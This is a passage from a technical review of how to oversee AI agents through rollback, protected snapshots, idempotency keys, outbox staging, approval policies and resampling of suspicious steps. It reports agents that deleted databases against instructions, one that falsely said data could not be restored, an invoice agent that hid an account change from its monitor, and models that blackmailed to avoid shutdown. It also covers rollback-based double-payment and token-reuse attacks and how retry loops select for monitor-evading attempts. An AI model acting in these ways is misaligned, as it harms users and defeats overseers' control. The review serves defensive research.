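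In a quarter of the 5,760 runs, the model received no help. In the others it received a notice that something was wrong, the location of the mistake, or guidance on how to repair it. The models corrected the mistake in 11% of cases with guidance, but in only about 2% with no help, with a notice, or with the location, so showing most models where the mistake was barely helped.

Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete only if the agent also finishes the task and leaves protected data intact. If there is a user, the agent must also tell them about the mistake. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with guidance. Some of the mistakes could not be fixed, and the researchers did not know whether many others could be. Among only the mistakes for which they had demonstrated a fix, the best model's rate with guidance was 54%.

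Task success hid many of these failures. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original mistake in place. In some of these, the agent had paid someone twice and the second payment was still there.

These findings strengthen the case for snapshots, since a restore does not require the agent to work out a repair. In nine runs, Dokme and colleagues could identify exactly when a mistake became impossible to correct with the available tools, and each time it was at the mistaken action itself. Only a copy of the data from before that action would have helped. But restoring the data does not change the agent. In one control experiment, the test software corrected the mistake before the model took over, and the model undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

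Zhuang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between rewinding and carrying on. They took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and continued each one both ways from identical copies. Carrying on rescued 8% of them and rewinding rescued 30%. Rewinding also raised checklist completion by an average of 12.2 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for carrying on. Neither measure shows which method leaves less damage behind.

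| Work | Who notices the problem | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GA-Rollback, by Li and colleagues | A second model | Task success |
| AgentRewind, by Zhuang and colleagues | The agent, with feedback from hidden checks | Task success and partial progress |
| *Recoverability*, by Zhang and Liu | Checks supplied by the researchers | Whether the system resumed from a permitted snapshot |
| *SecondChance*, by Dokme and colleagues | The agent, with varying amounts of help | Error correction, task success, side effects and honesty towards the user, without rollback |

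None of the four measured how much harm rollback prevents, and task success can be a misleading guide to it. When Zhuang and colleagues had a safety model block any action it judged unsafe, GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks. The lower success rate could mean that the safety model blocked harmless actions, or that it blocked shortcuts that would have passed the checklist but done damage elsewhere.

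### Retrying until the monitor is satisfied

If a harness keeps rolling an agent back until an attempt passes the monitor, it selects for attempts that pass. Some of these will be good, and others will be bad in ways the monitor cannot detect.

Suppose the invoice agent reports the account change honestly in 50% of attempts. In 40% it hides the change and the monitor catches it, and in the remaining 10% it hides the change and the monitor misses it. If the harness stops for good at the first alarm, 10% of runs end in an undetected bad payment. If it retries until an attempt passes, the share is

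missed ÷ (honest + missed) = 10 ÷ (50 + 10) ≈ 17%

The effect is much larger with a worse agent. If 10% of attempts are honest, 80% are bad and the monitor catches them, and 10% are bad and it misses them, then half of accepted attempts are bad. Stopping at the first alarm would have limited accepted bad attempts to 10% of invoices, though most invoices would then go to a person.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chances. A note about the failed attempt changes them, and it could do so in either direction. The agent may learn that it should mention the account, or learn to mention it in a way the manager will overlook.

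The existing experiments give little evidence about which is more likely. In the AgentRewind tests, the hidden checklist that guided the retries also decided whether the agent had succeeded, so the 87.8% figure cannot show whether work that passed the checks was bad in other respects. GA-Rollback is a slightly better test because the assistant triggered the retries and the benchmark scored the result separately. Success rose in the original experiments, which suggests that retrying against an imperfect checker can produce real improvements, although the gains mostly disappeared when Yu and colleagues used other models. The agent had nothing to gain by deceiving the checker in either case. The AppWorld result shows the risk of weak checks, since selecting runs by that task test would have accepted all 40 that left the mistake in place.

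Limiting retries reduces the problem, as does using a final check that differs from the one guiding the retries. Rejected attempts should also count as evidence about the agent. One of Zhang and Liu's systems stops after three recovery attempts and records every attempt in a log outside the restorable state, so a rollback cannot erase the record. An overseer who sees that the invoice agent twice tried to hide the account before producing an acceptable message has good reason not to send that message automatically.

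### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin wrote on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database without permission. The agent also told him, falsely, that the data could not be restored. A Replit spokesperson said that the company's checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had hallucinated, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* Replit then changed the agent so that it searches the company's documentation before answering questions about restoring data.

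The snapshot worked in this case, but the user had relied on the agent to find out whether it existed. An agent's statements about recovery can be wrong, like any other model output, and an agent that has just done something wrong is a particularly poor source. Users need a list of snapshots and a restore button that do not depend on the agent.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, which led to a 30-hour outage. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had given a routine task to the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When asked why, the agent wrote that it had deleted a database volume, a unit of storage, to fix a mismatch in login credentials, and that it should have asked first. It had also ignored an instruction not to take destructive actions without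 permission.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, said at first that the past three months of reservations were gone, which suggests that the newest copy he could use at the time was about three months old. PocketOS recovered its data two days later, but its customers had no access to their bookings until then.

An agent with permission to delete a storage volume can also delete any backups on that volume. Moving the backups elsewhere does not help if the agent's credentials also work there. A written instruction is not enough either, since the PocketOS agent had one. Snapshots should therefore be kept in a separate account, with credentials that the agent never receives. The agent may ask for a rollback, but it should not be able to delete or alter a snapshot. In the system by Yu and colleagues, a request only triggers a review, and the reviewer decides whether to go back and how far.

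The rules for using snapshots need the same protection. Zhang and Liu simulated an attack in which software on the agent's side expanded the list of permitted actions. The checking program accepted the run when it took its copy of the rules from that software, but detected the change when it used a copy the overseer had saved beforehand. By then, the forbidden action had already taken effect.

Even with separate credentials, an agent can push the clean copy out of a store that keeps a fixed number of snapshots and discards the oldest, by making many small edits. Keeping snapshots for a fixed time prevents this, provided the store has enough space and raises an alarm when it begins to run out.

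## What cannot be undone once an action reaches the outside world?

Well-protected snapshots let a company recover its own data, but they don't reverse a payment that the bank has already made. An agent restored to a point before the payment may also repeat it. Designers of fault-tolerant computers faced this problem decades before language models existed, and some of their solutions carry over to agents.

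### The output commit problem

A printer cannot erase a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has dispensed. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues use these examples in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* to explain the output commit problem. A system that may have to roll back should send output to the outside world only after ensuring that no later failure will return it to a point before the output was sent.

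Suppose a cash machine pays out $100 and its computer crashes before saving the new balance. The computer restarts from an older snapshot, in which the customer still has the $100, and may pay it out again. The simplest remedy is to save the new balance before paying. In 1985 the computer scientists Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini proposed a faster method, described in their patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*. Machines inside the system keep working and exchanging messages before they have safely stored their logs. Only messages to the outside have to wait until the system has logged every earlier message they depend on.

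This method assumes that a program restored to an earlier state and given the same inputs will do exactly the same thing again, which a language model usually won't. The method also protects only against crashes. A complete log lets the cash machine return to its state after the payment, so that its records agree with the money that has left. An overseer who rolls back the invoice agent wants to return to the state before the payment, because the payment was wrong, and no log makes that possible. Oversight therefore needs a stricter condition, under which an action is released only if someone has good reason to think that nobody will want to reverse it.

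### Four kinds of action

How much checking an action deserves depends partly on what it would take to reverse it.

| Kind of action | What reversal takes | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | A snapshot | The agent edits the local ledger | Nothing, if the snapshot covers the file |
| Reversible by request | The service's own undo or cancel function | The agent schedules a payment for tomorrow | A record of the cancelled payment |
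| Only compensable | A new action that offsets the first | The agent completes a payment and the company has to ask for a refund | Two transactions, any fees, and a period without the money |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | The agent emails customers' bank details to a stranger | The whole effect |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses slightly different categories (compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable) and requires explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions.

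An action's place in the table can change over time and differ between services. The company can cancel a scheduled payment until the bank sends it. A deleted file is recoverable until the service empties its recycle bin. Some remote databases can create branches of their data, and Guo and colleagues name Neon and Dolt as examples. A harness could use these branches to give each copy of a run its own version of the database.

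Disclosing information is the clearest example of an action that cannot be undone. If an agent emails a company's confidential information to a stranger, the company can ask the stranger to delete the email, and the mail service may be able to remove it from the inbox, but the stranger may already have read or copied it. Passwords and access keys are a partial exception because their owner can replace them and make the disclosed ones useless, though this doesn't undo anything someone has already done with them.

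Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and judged 0.8% of them, about 8,000, irreversible. The figure depends on Claude's judgement, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is editing files. The share is probably higher for agents that handle payments or write to customers.

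### Why a restored agent may pay twice

*ACRFence* shows how restoring an agent can turn one payment into two. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob, who also controls a receipt service that the agent uses.

1. The harness takes a snapshot just before the transfer.
2. The agent generates a random reference number and sends the transfer. The bank pays Bob $500.
3. The agent asks the receipt service for confirmation, and Bob's service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
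4. The harness restores the snapshot, in which the transfer has not yet happened.
5. The agent generates a different reference number and sends the transfer again. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that number, so it pays Bob another $500.

Bob now has $1,000, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records. If he crashes the agent *n* times in this way, he receives $500 × (*n* + 1).

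Banks and other services already guard against accidental repeats with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries out a repeated request only once. This works if the caller sends the same key again. An ordinary program can be written to do so, for example by saving the key before the first attempt. But a restored model writes its request again from scratch, and may change the reference number, the wording or the recipient.

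The researchers tested the attack on Claude Code, running a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 70%, and the researchers placed the snapshot at the most vulnerable moment. Still, the result is easy to believe, because a random reference number will almost never repeat. The double payment in Wu and colleagues' invoice workflow, which used LangGraph, also followed a rollback.

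A second attack reuses an approval. An employee asks the agent to delete the data of Alice, a customer who has requested the deletion. The manager approves it with a single-use token, a piece of data that authorises one action, and the agent deletes Alice's data. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, when it still held the token and had no record of using it, and tells it to delete Bob's data instead.

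Reusing an approval token worked in both trials in which the approval service checked only the token's digital signature. When the service also kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two trials are too few to show how often an agent would go along with the request. The small number matters less for the service's side of the attack, since a signature looks the same on the first use and the second. The list of used tokens therefore has to be stored where a rollback won't affect it. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens, reported that a used token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of Vault itself.

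The researchers also searched 12 agent frameworks and tools for reports of similar trouble and found at least 45, with some for each of the 12. CrewAI resent emails, and retries in n8n caused repeated charges. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Some of the reports don't involve snapshots, such as one in which Claude Code reran a tool after the user had approved it. The survey shows that duplicate actions are a widespread problem, but it doesn't show how often restores cause them.

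### Recognising a repeated request

The harness can prevent the double payment to Bob by creating the idempotency key itself. It generates a key when the model first requests the payment, stores it outside the state that a rollback restores, and attaches it to every attempt. The bank then receives the same key even if the model words its second request differently, and returns the result of the first payment.

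Someone still has to decide what counts as the same payment. If the harness derives the key from the invoice number alone, the bank will refuse a legitimate second instalment. If the key also depends on the description, a reworded request gets a new key and the bank pays twice. The amount and recipient are better choices than the description, but they still don't distinguish a repeated request from a second, identical bill.

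Many services don't support keys, and those that do may keep them for a limited time. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that an expired key does not make a retry safe. They add that when a service recognises a key, its reply may describe only what happened the first time. If Bob has since returned the money, the reply may still report a successful payment.

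For services without keys, the harness can keep its own log of outside effects. This is the defence that *ACRFence* proposes. A program between the agent and its tools records every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and checking those that show the intention, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

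- If the new call matches an old one, the program returns the recorded result without contacting the bank.
- If the call differs in an important way, the program blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The action can go ahead only on an explicitly new branch of the run.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval, the program informs the agent before it makes the attempt.

The researchers have not built this defence, so nobody knows how accurate the comparison would be. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could fool it. After a false match, the agent would leave a genuine second bill unpaid and proceed as if it had paid. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the log also covers only the effects that someone or something has identified as irreversible.

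A crash can also happen after the bank makes the payment but before the harness logs it. The harness should therefore log each call before making it and add the result afterwards. If an entry has no result, the payment may or may not have happened.

### When nobody knows whether the action happened

A request that times out creates the same uncertainty, even without a crash. The bank may never have received the request, may have made the payment but failed to deliver its reply, or may still be working on it. Asking the bank does not always resolve the uncertainty. If the first request is still in progress, the bank can truthfully answer that there is no payment and then make it a minute later, so an agent that retried in the meantime would have paid twice.

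*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a cautious rule that blocks any automatic repeat of an action with an unknown outcome until there is enough evidence of what happened. Work may stop as a result. Zhu and colleagues tried to recover more of it by considering every state of the outside world that fits the evidence so far. Their system refuses an action if it would break a safety rule, such as the ban on duplicates, in any of these states, however unlikely. A planner then recommends one of the remaining actions, such as waiting, asking the service, retrying with a valid key or handing the task to a person.

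Two language models attempted simulated tasks in 58 pairs of runs, once with the planner's advice and once with only the evidence. They reached a confirmed, safe completion in 30 runs with the advice and in 9 with only the evidence. The same safety check screened every action in both conditions and kept every run from adding a new violation.

Sophisticated planning may not be necessary. In a separate test without language models, the planner completed 28 of 37 tasks, and so did three simpler policies. All four had information that a real harness would rarely get, including the possible outcomes of each request and how long each could take. A company that uses an ordinary bank would have to estimate these, and an overly optimistic estimate could allow a duplicate.

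### Offsetting what has already happened

An overseer who knows that a bad payment went through can't erase it, but can offset it with a compensating action such as a refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on sagas, a database technique from 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that offsets it. If a later step fails, the system runs these operations in reverse order. An agent that has created an order, reserved goods and paid for them would first get the refund, then release the goods and finally cancel the order. If it cancelled the order first, the refund might have no order to refer to.

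Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues, combines this with ordinary rollback. It first offsets the outside calls made since the snapshot, starting with the latest, and then restores the local files. That way, the local records of the payments are still available if a refund fails.

Refunds can fail. The recipient may refuse, or may have emptied the account. The refund request can time out, leaving the harness without confirmation that the refund happened. The request also needs permission, which may have expired since the original action. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, and none tested how to reverse an outside effect after the authority for the original action had lapsed.

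*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for prompting a language model to work out the inputs of compensating calls, since the model may invent them. For a payment, a harness can avoid this risk by recording the correct refund request when the agent makes the payment, because the amount and the account are known then.

Compensation can also hide a problem from an overseer who checks only the result. If the agent pays twice and then recovers one payment, the balance is right, but the agent still made an unauthorised payment and may do so again. Zhu and colleagues therefore check the full history of effects as well as the final state.

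### Holding actions back

Protection against irreversible actions is only effective before they happen. The harness can let the agent work normally on a private copy of its files while holding every outgoing message or payment in a queue, called an outbox. When the agent finishes, a check of the whole task determines whether the contents of the outbox are released or discarded.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system, *Cordon*, which also tracks which sources the agent derived each result from. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and prepares a message for the staff chat. Each step looks reasonable by itself. Cordon can connect the message to the secret even when the summary has changed the wording, and can stop the message before anyone reads it.

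The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each containing a risky effect. Without protection, the agent caused the effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 more after the effect had occurred, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so real attacks would probably get through more often. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, since every workflow was risky. But on samples of ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on τ-bench, and 100% either way on Terminal-Bench).

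An outbox works only if every outside effect passes through it. Cordon blocks tools whose effects it cannot observe, or records that they crossed the boundary. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes such a gap in systems that save all of an agent's changes to shared records at once. If the system cancels the save, the records stay unchanged, but any emails and payments the tools sent along the way have already gone out.

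Some tasks require outside effects partway through. The invoice agent needs the manager's answer before it can pay, so its harness has to check and release the approval request in the middle of the run. A later check can stop the payment but cannot take back a misleading message that the manager has already read. An agent that negotiates with a supplier by email would need a release for each email it sends. Staging is most useful when the outside effects come last, as when an agent researches and writes a report, then sends it.

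Elnozahy and colleagues distinguish the delay that protection adds before an output leaves from the slowdown it causes in the system's other work. Both effects appear in Cordon's results. When an approver accepted every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, an increase of 22.7%. When the approver rejected them, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. These approvals took only seconds, but a manager in a meeting could delay the same task by an hour.

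A fixed delay is simpler than a full check. Many email programs use one to let people cancel a message shortly after pressing "send". The delay helps only if it is longer than the time needed to notice a problem. If a monitor takes 40 minutes to flag a bad payment, a one-hour hold would stop it, but half an hour would be too short. An hour's delay makes no difference to an invoice due the next day, but it would make an agent useless for live customer chat.

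### Deciding which actions need a person

Sending every action to a person would make most agents too slow to be worth using. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose choosing the amount of scrutiny by weighing the risk of each action against the cost of checking it. Their system first sorts actions into read-only, reversible, compensable and irreversible ones, which determines the available checks. A trial run in a sandbox, for example, is no option for an irreversible transfer. For each available option it then calculates:

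total cost = *p* × *c* × *γ* + *λ* × computation + *μ* × interruption

Here *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *c* is the harm if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *γ* is the share of errors that the option fails to prevent. The weights *λ* and *μ* express how much the company minds extra computation and interruptions. In one of the paper's settings, human approval carries a fixed penalty of about 0.054 and lets through 4% of errors.

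A rule based only on the probability of error would treat two actions alike if each had a 20% chance of being wrong, even if one could do far more harm. A database lookup with a possible harm of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 if the agent goes ahead, which is less than the expected loss from asking anyone. An irreversible payment with a possible harm of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.18 without a check and about 0.06 with approval, so the agent asks a person to approve it.

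The researchers compared several rules in a simulation with 6,000 runs of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. The last four rules in the table used the same amount of computation.

| How the system chose what to check | Runs with a seriously harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Probability of error | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Probability × harm | 5.8% | 12.6% |
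| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.5% | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from taking harm into account. CASEL's full calculation did slightly worse than simply multiplying probability by harm, but it needed about 30% fewer approvals. It still needs nearly two approvals in a run of 20 actions.

Zhang and colleagues used no real agents or human approvers, and they assumed how well each check works. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, the share of CASEL's runs with a seriously harmful error rose from 7.0% to 21.0%. Their assumption that approval prevents 96% of errors looks optimistic for the invoice run, in which the manager approved the payment without knowing that the account had changed. The harness could make approval more reliable by writing the request itself and showing the invoice's account next to the one in the supplier's record, instead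 of forwarding whatever the agent wrote.

People also approve fewer actions individually as they get used to an agent. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns instead of 5%, which suggests many of them were still watching. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise edits that a snapshot can undo, but it comes too late for a payment or an email. A harness that lets users switch off routine approvals should therefore keep a separate approval for irreversible actions.

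## What does resampling a suspicious step reveal?

While the harness holds back a suspicious action, an overseer can resample the step that led to it. For the invoice agent, that step is the approval request, which omits the new account number.

### Estimating the probability

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the prefix, which here ends just before the agent starts to reason about its message.
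2. Have the same model write *n* continuations, with the original sampling settings.
3. Classify each continuation as bad or acceptable, using a rule chosen before anyone reads them.
4. Divide the number of bad continuations, *k*, by *n*. This estimates *p*, the probability of the bad action from that point.

The original message should not count as one of the draws. The overseer picked this step because the message was bad, so including it would push the estimate up.

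An estimate from a limited number of draws needs an interval around it. With *e* = *k*/*n*, the usual 95% interval is

*e* ± 1.96 × √(*e* × (1 − *e*) / *n*)

If 30 of 100 resampled messages omit the account number, the estimated omission rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 39%. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the interval's width.

This formula fails when no draw is bad, because it then gives an interval of zero width. The overseer can instead look for the largest *p* that would still have a 5% chance of producing no bad draws:

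(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With zero cases in 50 draws, *p* could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Drug researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives their shortcut, an upper limit of 3/*n*, which is 6% here. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also allows stricter confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit after 50 draws with no cases rises to 8.8%.

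The same equation gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing the bad action at least once:

| True probability of the bad action | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A handful of draws will usually miss rare behaviour. If each draw has a 2% chance of producing a bad action, ten draws have an 82% chance of containing none. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero after a few samples and settled at a higher level only after more.

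Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a phishing email. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single reply, choosing the most probable token at each step. When the 10,000 replies were sampled randomly, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Many of these requests get a harmful reply only once in thousands of attempts, which matters to a company that serves millions of users.

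Few overseers can run 10,000 draws for every suspicious step. With a hundred draws, they can recognise behaviour that is common at that point, but they can't rule out behaviour that happens once in a thousand runs. At that rate, an agent that handles 20,000 invoices a month would do it about twenty times a month.

### A tendency or a slip?

If most of the draws repeat the bad action, the agent has a tendency to act that way in that context, though it may behave quite differently with another invoice. If few or none repeat it, there are several possible explanations, and the count alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The original action may have been a slip, meaning an unlucky result of random sampling, or an unusual choice made for a good reason, or the draws may fail to reproduce something that was present in the original run.

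| Draws that repeat the action | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Something in this run prompts it | The rate falls when the overseer removes the late-fee warning |
| Most | The agent does it generally | The rate is similar for unrelated invoices |
| Few | A slip | The record is complete, and other runs contain the same mistake at a similar low rate |
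| Few | An unusual but reasonable choice | Someone who knows the task finds a justification in the record |
| Few or none | The restored conditions differ from the original ones | Part of the model's input is missing, or the rate rises once the overseer restores it |

The number of runs that people have monitored also helps to interpret the result. If none of 300 draws repeats the omission, *p* is probably below 1%. A monitor that has read 20,000 messages will come across some events that rare, so a slip is a natural explanation. If this was the agent's first invoice, a slip would be a considerable coincidence, and the overseer should check whether the copy matches the original run. The harness may have lost the model's hidden reasoning, the company may have updated the model, or the model may have noticed that it was being replayed.

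Resampling from an edited context can test whether something in that context prompts the action. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this method to agents that search for documents. It deletes one document from a list of ten, continues from the logged prefix, and repeats this for every document and every search. It attributes any later difference to the deleted document. If sampling is random, that attribution is justified only when continuations from the unedited context serve as a baseline.

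To rule out variation caused by tools, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) paired 19 tasks with ten simulated tools that behave deterministically.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' errors are consistent. They used the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance

where bias is the consistent part of the error and variance the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same task.

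Slips should therefore be common in long agent runs. But Hägele and colleagues mostly studied wrong answers and failed code, and harmful actions may follow a different pattern. They also sampled whole attempts, and an agent that goes wrong in only a tenth of its attempts may still go wrong nearly every time when resampled from a late point in one of the bad ones.

### Which sentences in the reasoning mattered?

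An overseer who finds a tendency will want to know where in the agent's reasoning it arises. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. For each sentence, the researchers compared the answers from 100 continuations that kept it with the answers from 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place.

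The new sentence often means the same as the old one, in which case the comparison reveals little. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations in which it had a different meaning, as judged by software that measures similarity between sentences. They call the result counterfactual importance:

importance(*S*) = D_KL[ p(*A′* | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ p(*A*) ]

*S* is the original sentence and *T* its replacement, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". *A* is the final answer with the original sentence in place, and *A′* is the answer with the replacement. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

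D_KL[*P* ‖ *Q*] = sum over all answers *a* of *P*(*a*) × ln(*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*))

A sentence's importance is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the invoice agent hides the account number in 80% of continuations that keep the sentence "the supplier must have changed banks", and in 20% of those that replace it with a different sentence. The sentence's importance is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.83.

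The researchers used DeepSeek's R1-Distill Qwen-14B model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, 20 in all, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than those in which it recalled facts or calculated.

In one problem, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began with a plausible shortcut, multiplying five digits by four to get 20. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, fell steadily from the sixth sentence of its reasoning to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, they could not detect this turning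 point, because the model had not yet done the calculations.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a simpler measure:

advantage = probability of the outcome after the step − probability before it

Unlike the divergence, the change in the final answer's probability shows the direction of a step's effect. Researchers estimated this change from 50 continuations at each step of Qwen3 models' solutions to mathematics problems. In one solution, two steps looked almost the same because the model wondered in both whether it had made an error. One had no effect on the final answer, while the other raised its probability from about 52% to 94%.

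The researchers then tested whether other models could find the important steps by reading the text. In the main test, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the estimated maximum that sampling noise allows. Judges trained for the task did better on solutions with wrong answers, where 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked highest were important, than on correct solutions, where only 8% to 16% were. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may therefore overlook the sentence that determined its action. However, the evidence comes from small models doing mathematics, and harmful decisions may be easier to recognise.

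Testing every step also produces false alarms. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who tests 400 harmless steps separately should expect about 20. Du and colleagues reduced these by looking for lasting changes in the probability along the whole sequence instead of judging each step alone.

### Do an agent's stated reasons explain its actions?

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues applied these ideas to blackmail in *Thought Branches*, the study that found handwritten edits to be weak. In the test scenario, an email agent at a fictional company learns from its inbox that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

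Macar and colleagues tested this on four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the results into categories ranging from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

A model that loses a sentence may simply write the same thing again a few lines later. The researchers therefore measured each sentence's resilience, which is the number of times they had to resample before its content stopped coming back:

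1. Resample from the sentence's position.
2. Search the new text for the closest match to the original sentence.
3. If the match is close enough, add one to the count and resample from there.
4. If it isn't, stop. The count is the sentence's resilience.

They then calculated a stricter form of importance, using only continuations in which the idea never returned:

importance++(*Sᵢ*) = D_KL[ p(*A′* | *Tⱼ* ≉ *Sᵢ* for every *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ p(*A*) ]

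Here *i* is the position of the original sentence, and *Tⱼ* is the sentence at position *j* in the new text.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove. Their content disappeared after about one to four rounds in all four models, and removing it barely changed the outcome. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Sentences that planned the blackmail, such as a proposal to email the executive about his affair, affected the outcome more. Scores on the simpler measure had been about equal for all kinds of sentences, because they included continuations in which the idea came back.

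Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was probably a rationalisation, but they do not treat the result as proof that self-preservation plays no role. The wording of a chain of thought may not match what happens inside the model, and the emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout. The experiment therefore tested whether the model's writing about survival matters. To test whether the threat of shutdown matters, an overseer would have to edit the emails.

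An overseer of the invoice agent should not accept "the supplier must have changed banks" as the reason for the omission just because the agent wrote it. If the agent makes the omission just as often after that idea is removed, something else is responsible.

### A second opinion before the agent acts

Mapping a whole chain of thought of 144 sentences, at 100 continuations per sentence, takes about 14,000 draws. Macar and colleagues therefore consider their method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. Checking one held action takes much less computation.

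Five samples are often enough to tell a strong tendency from a rare slip. If the invoice agent omits the account number 80% of the time, there is a 94% chance that at least three of five new messages will omit it. If it does so 10% of the time, the chance is below 1%. A company can generate the five messages in parallel, so the delay is roughly the time it takes to generate the slowest one and then classify them all.

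Researchers studying how to oversee untrusted models have tested resampling flagged actions, and developers also use resampling to make agents more reliable. In *RoboVerify* (2026), a robot's controlling model proposes five candidate actions and a verifier picks one. The five differed in substance in 44.2% of 3,863 decisions, for example when they would have moved the gripper to points more than three centimetres apart. The verifier's choice differed substantively from the first candidate in 25.2% of decisions. These figures don't show how often the verifier's choice was better than the first candidate.

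Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether agreement between runs predicts correct answers. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions required searching for and combining information. When a model's ten runs on a question took at most two different paths, 82% to 87% of the answers were correct. When they took four or more, 41% to 65% were correct, partly because harder questions cause more disagreement.

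Agreement between runs worked better for deciding when to trust an answer than for choosing one. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. When three of the models answered only if all three runs agreed, they got 87% to 88% of their answers right, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but left about four in ten questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro hardly improved. Three runs also cost three times as much as one.

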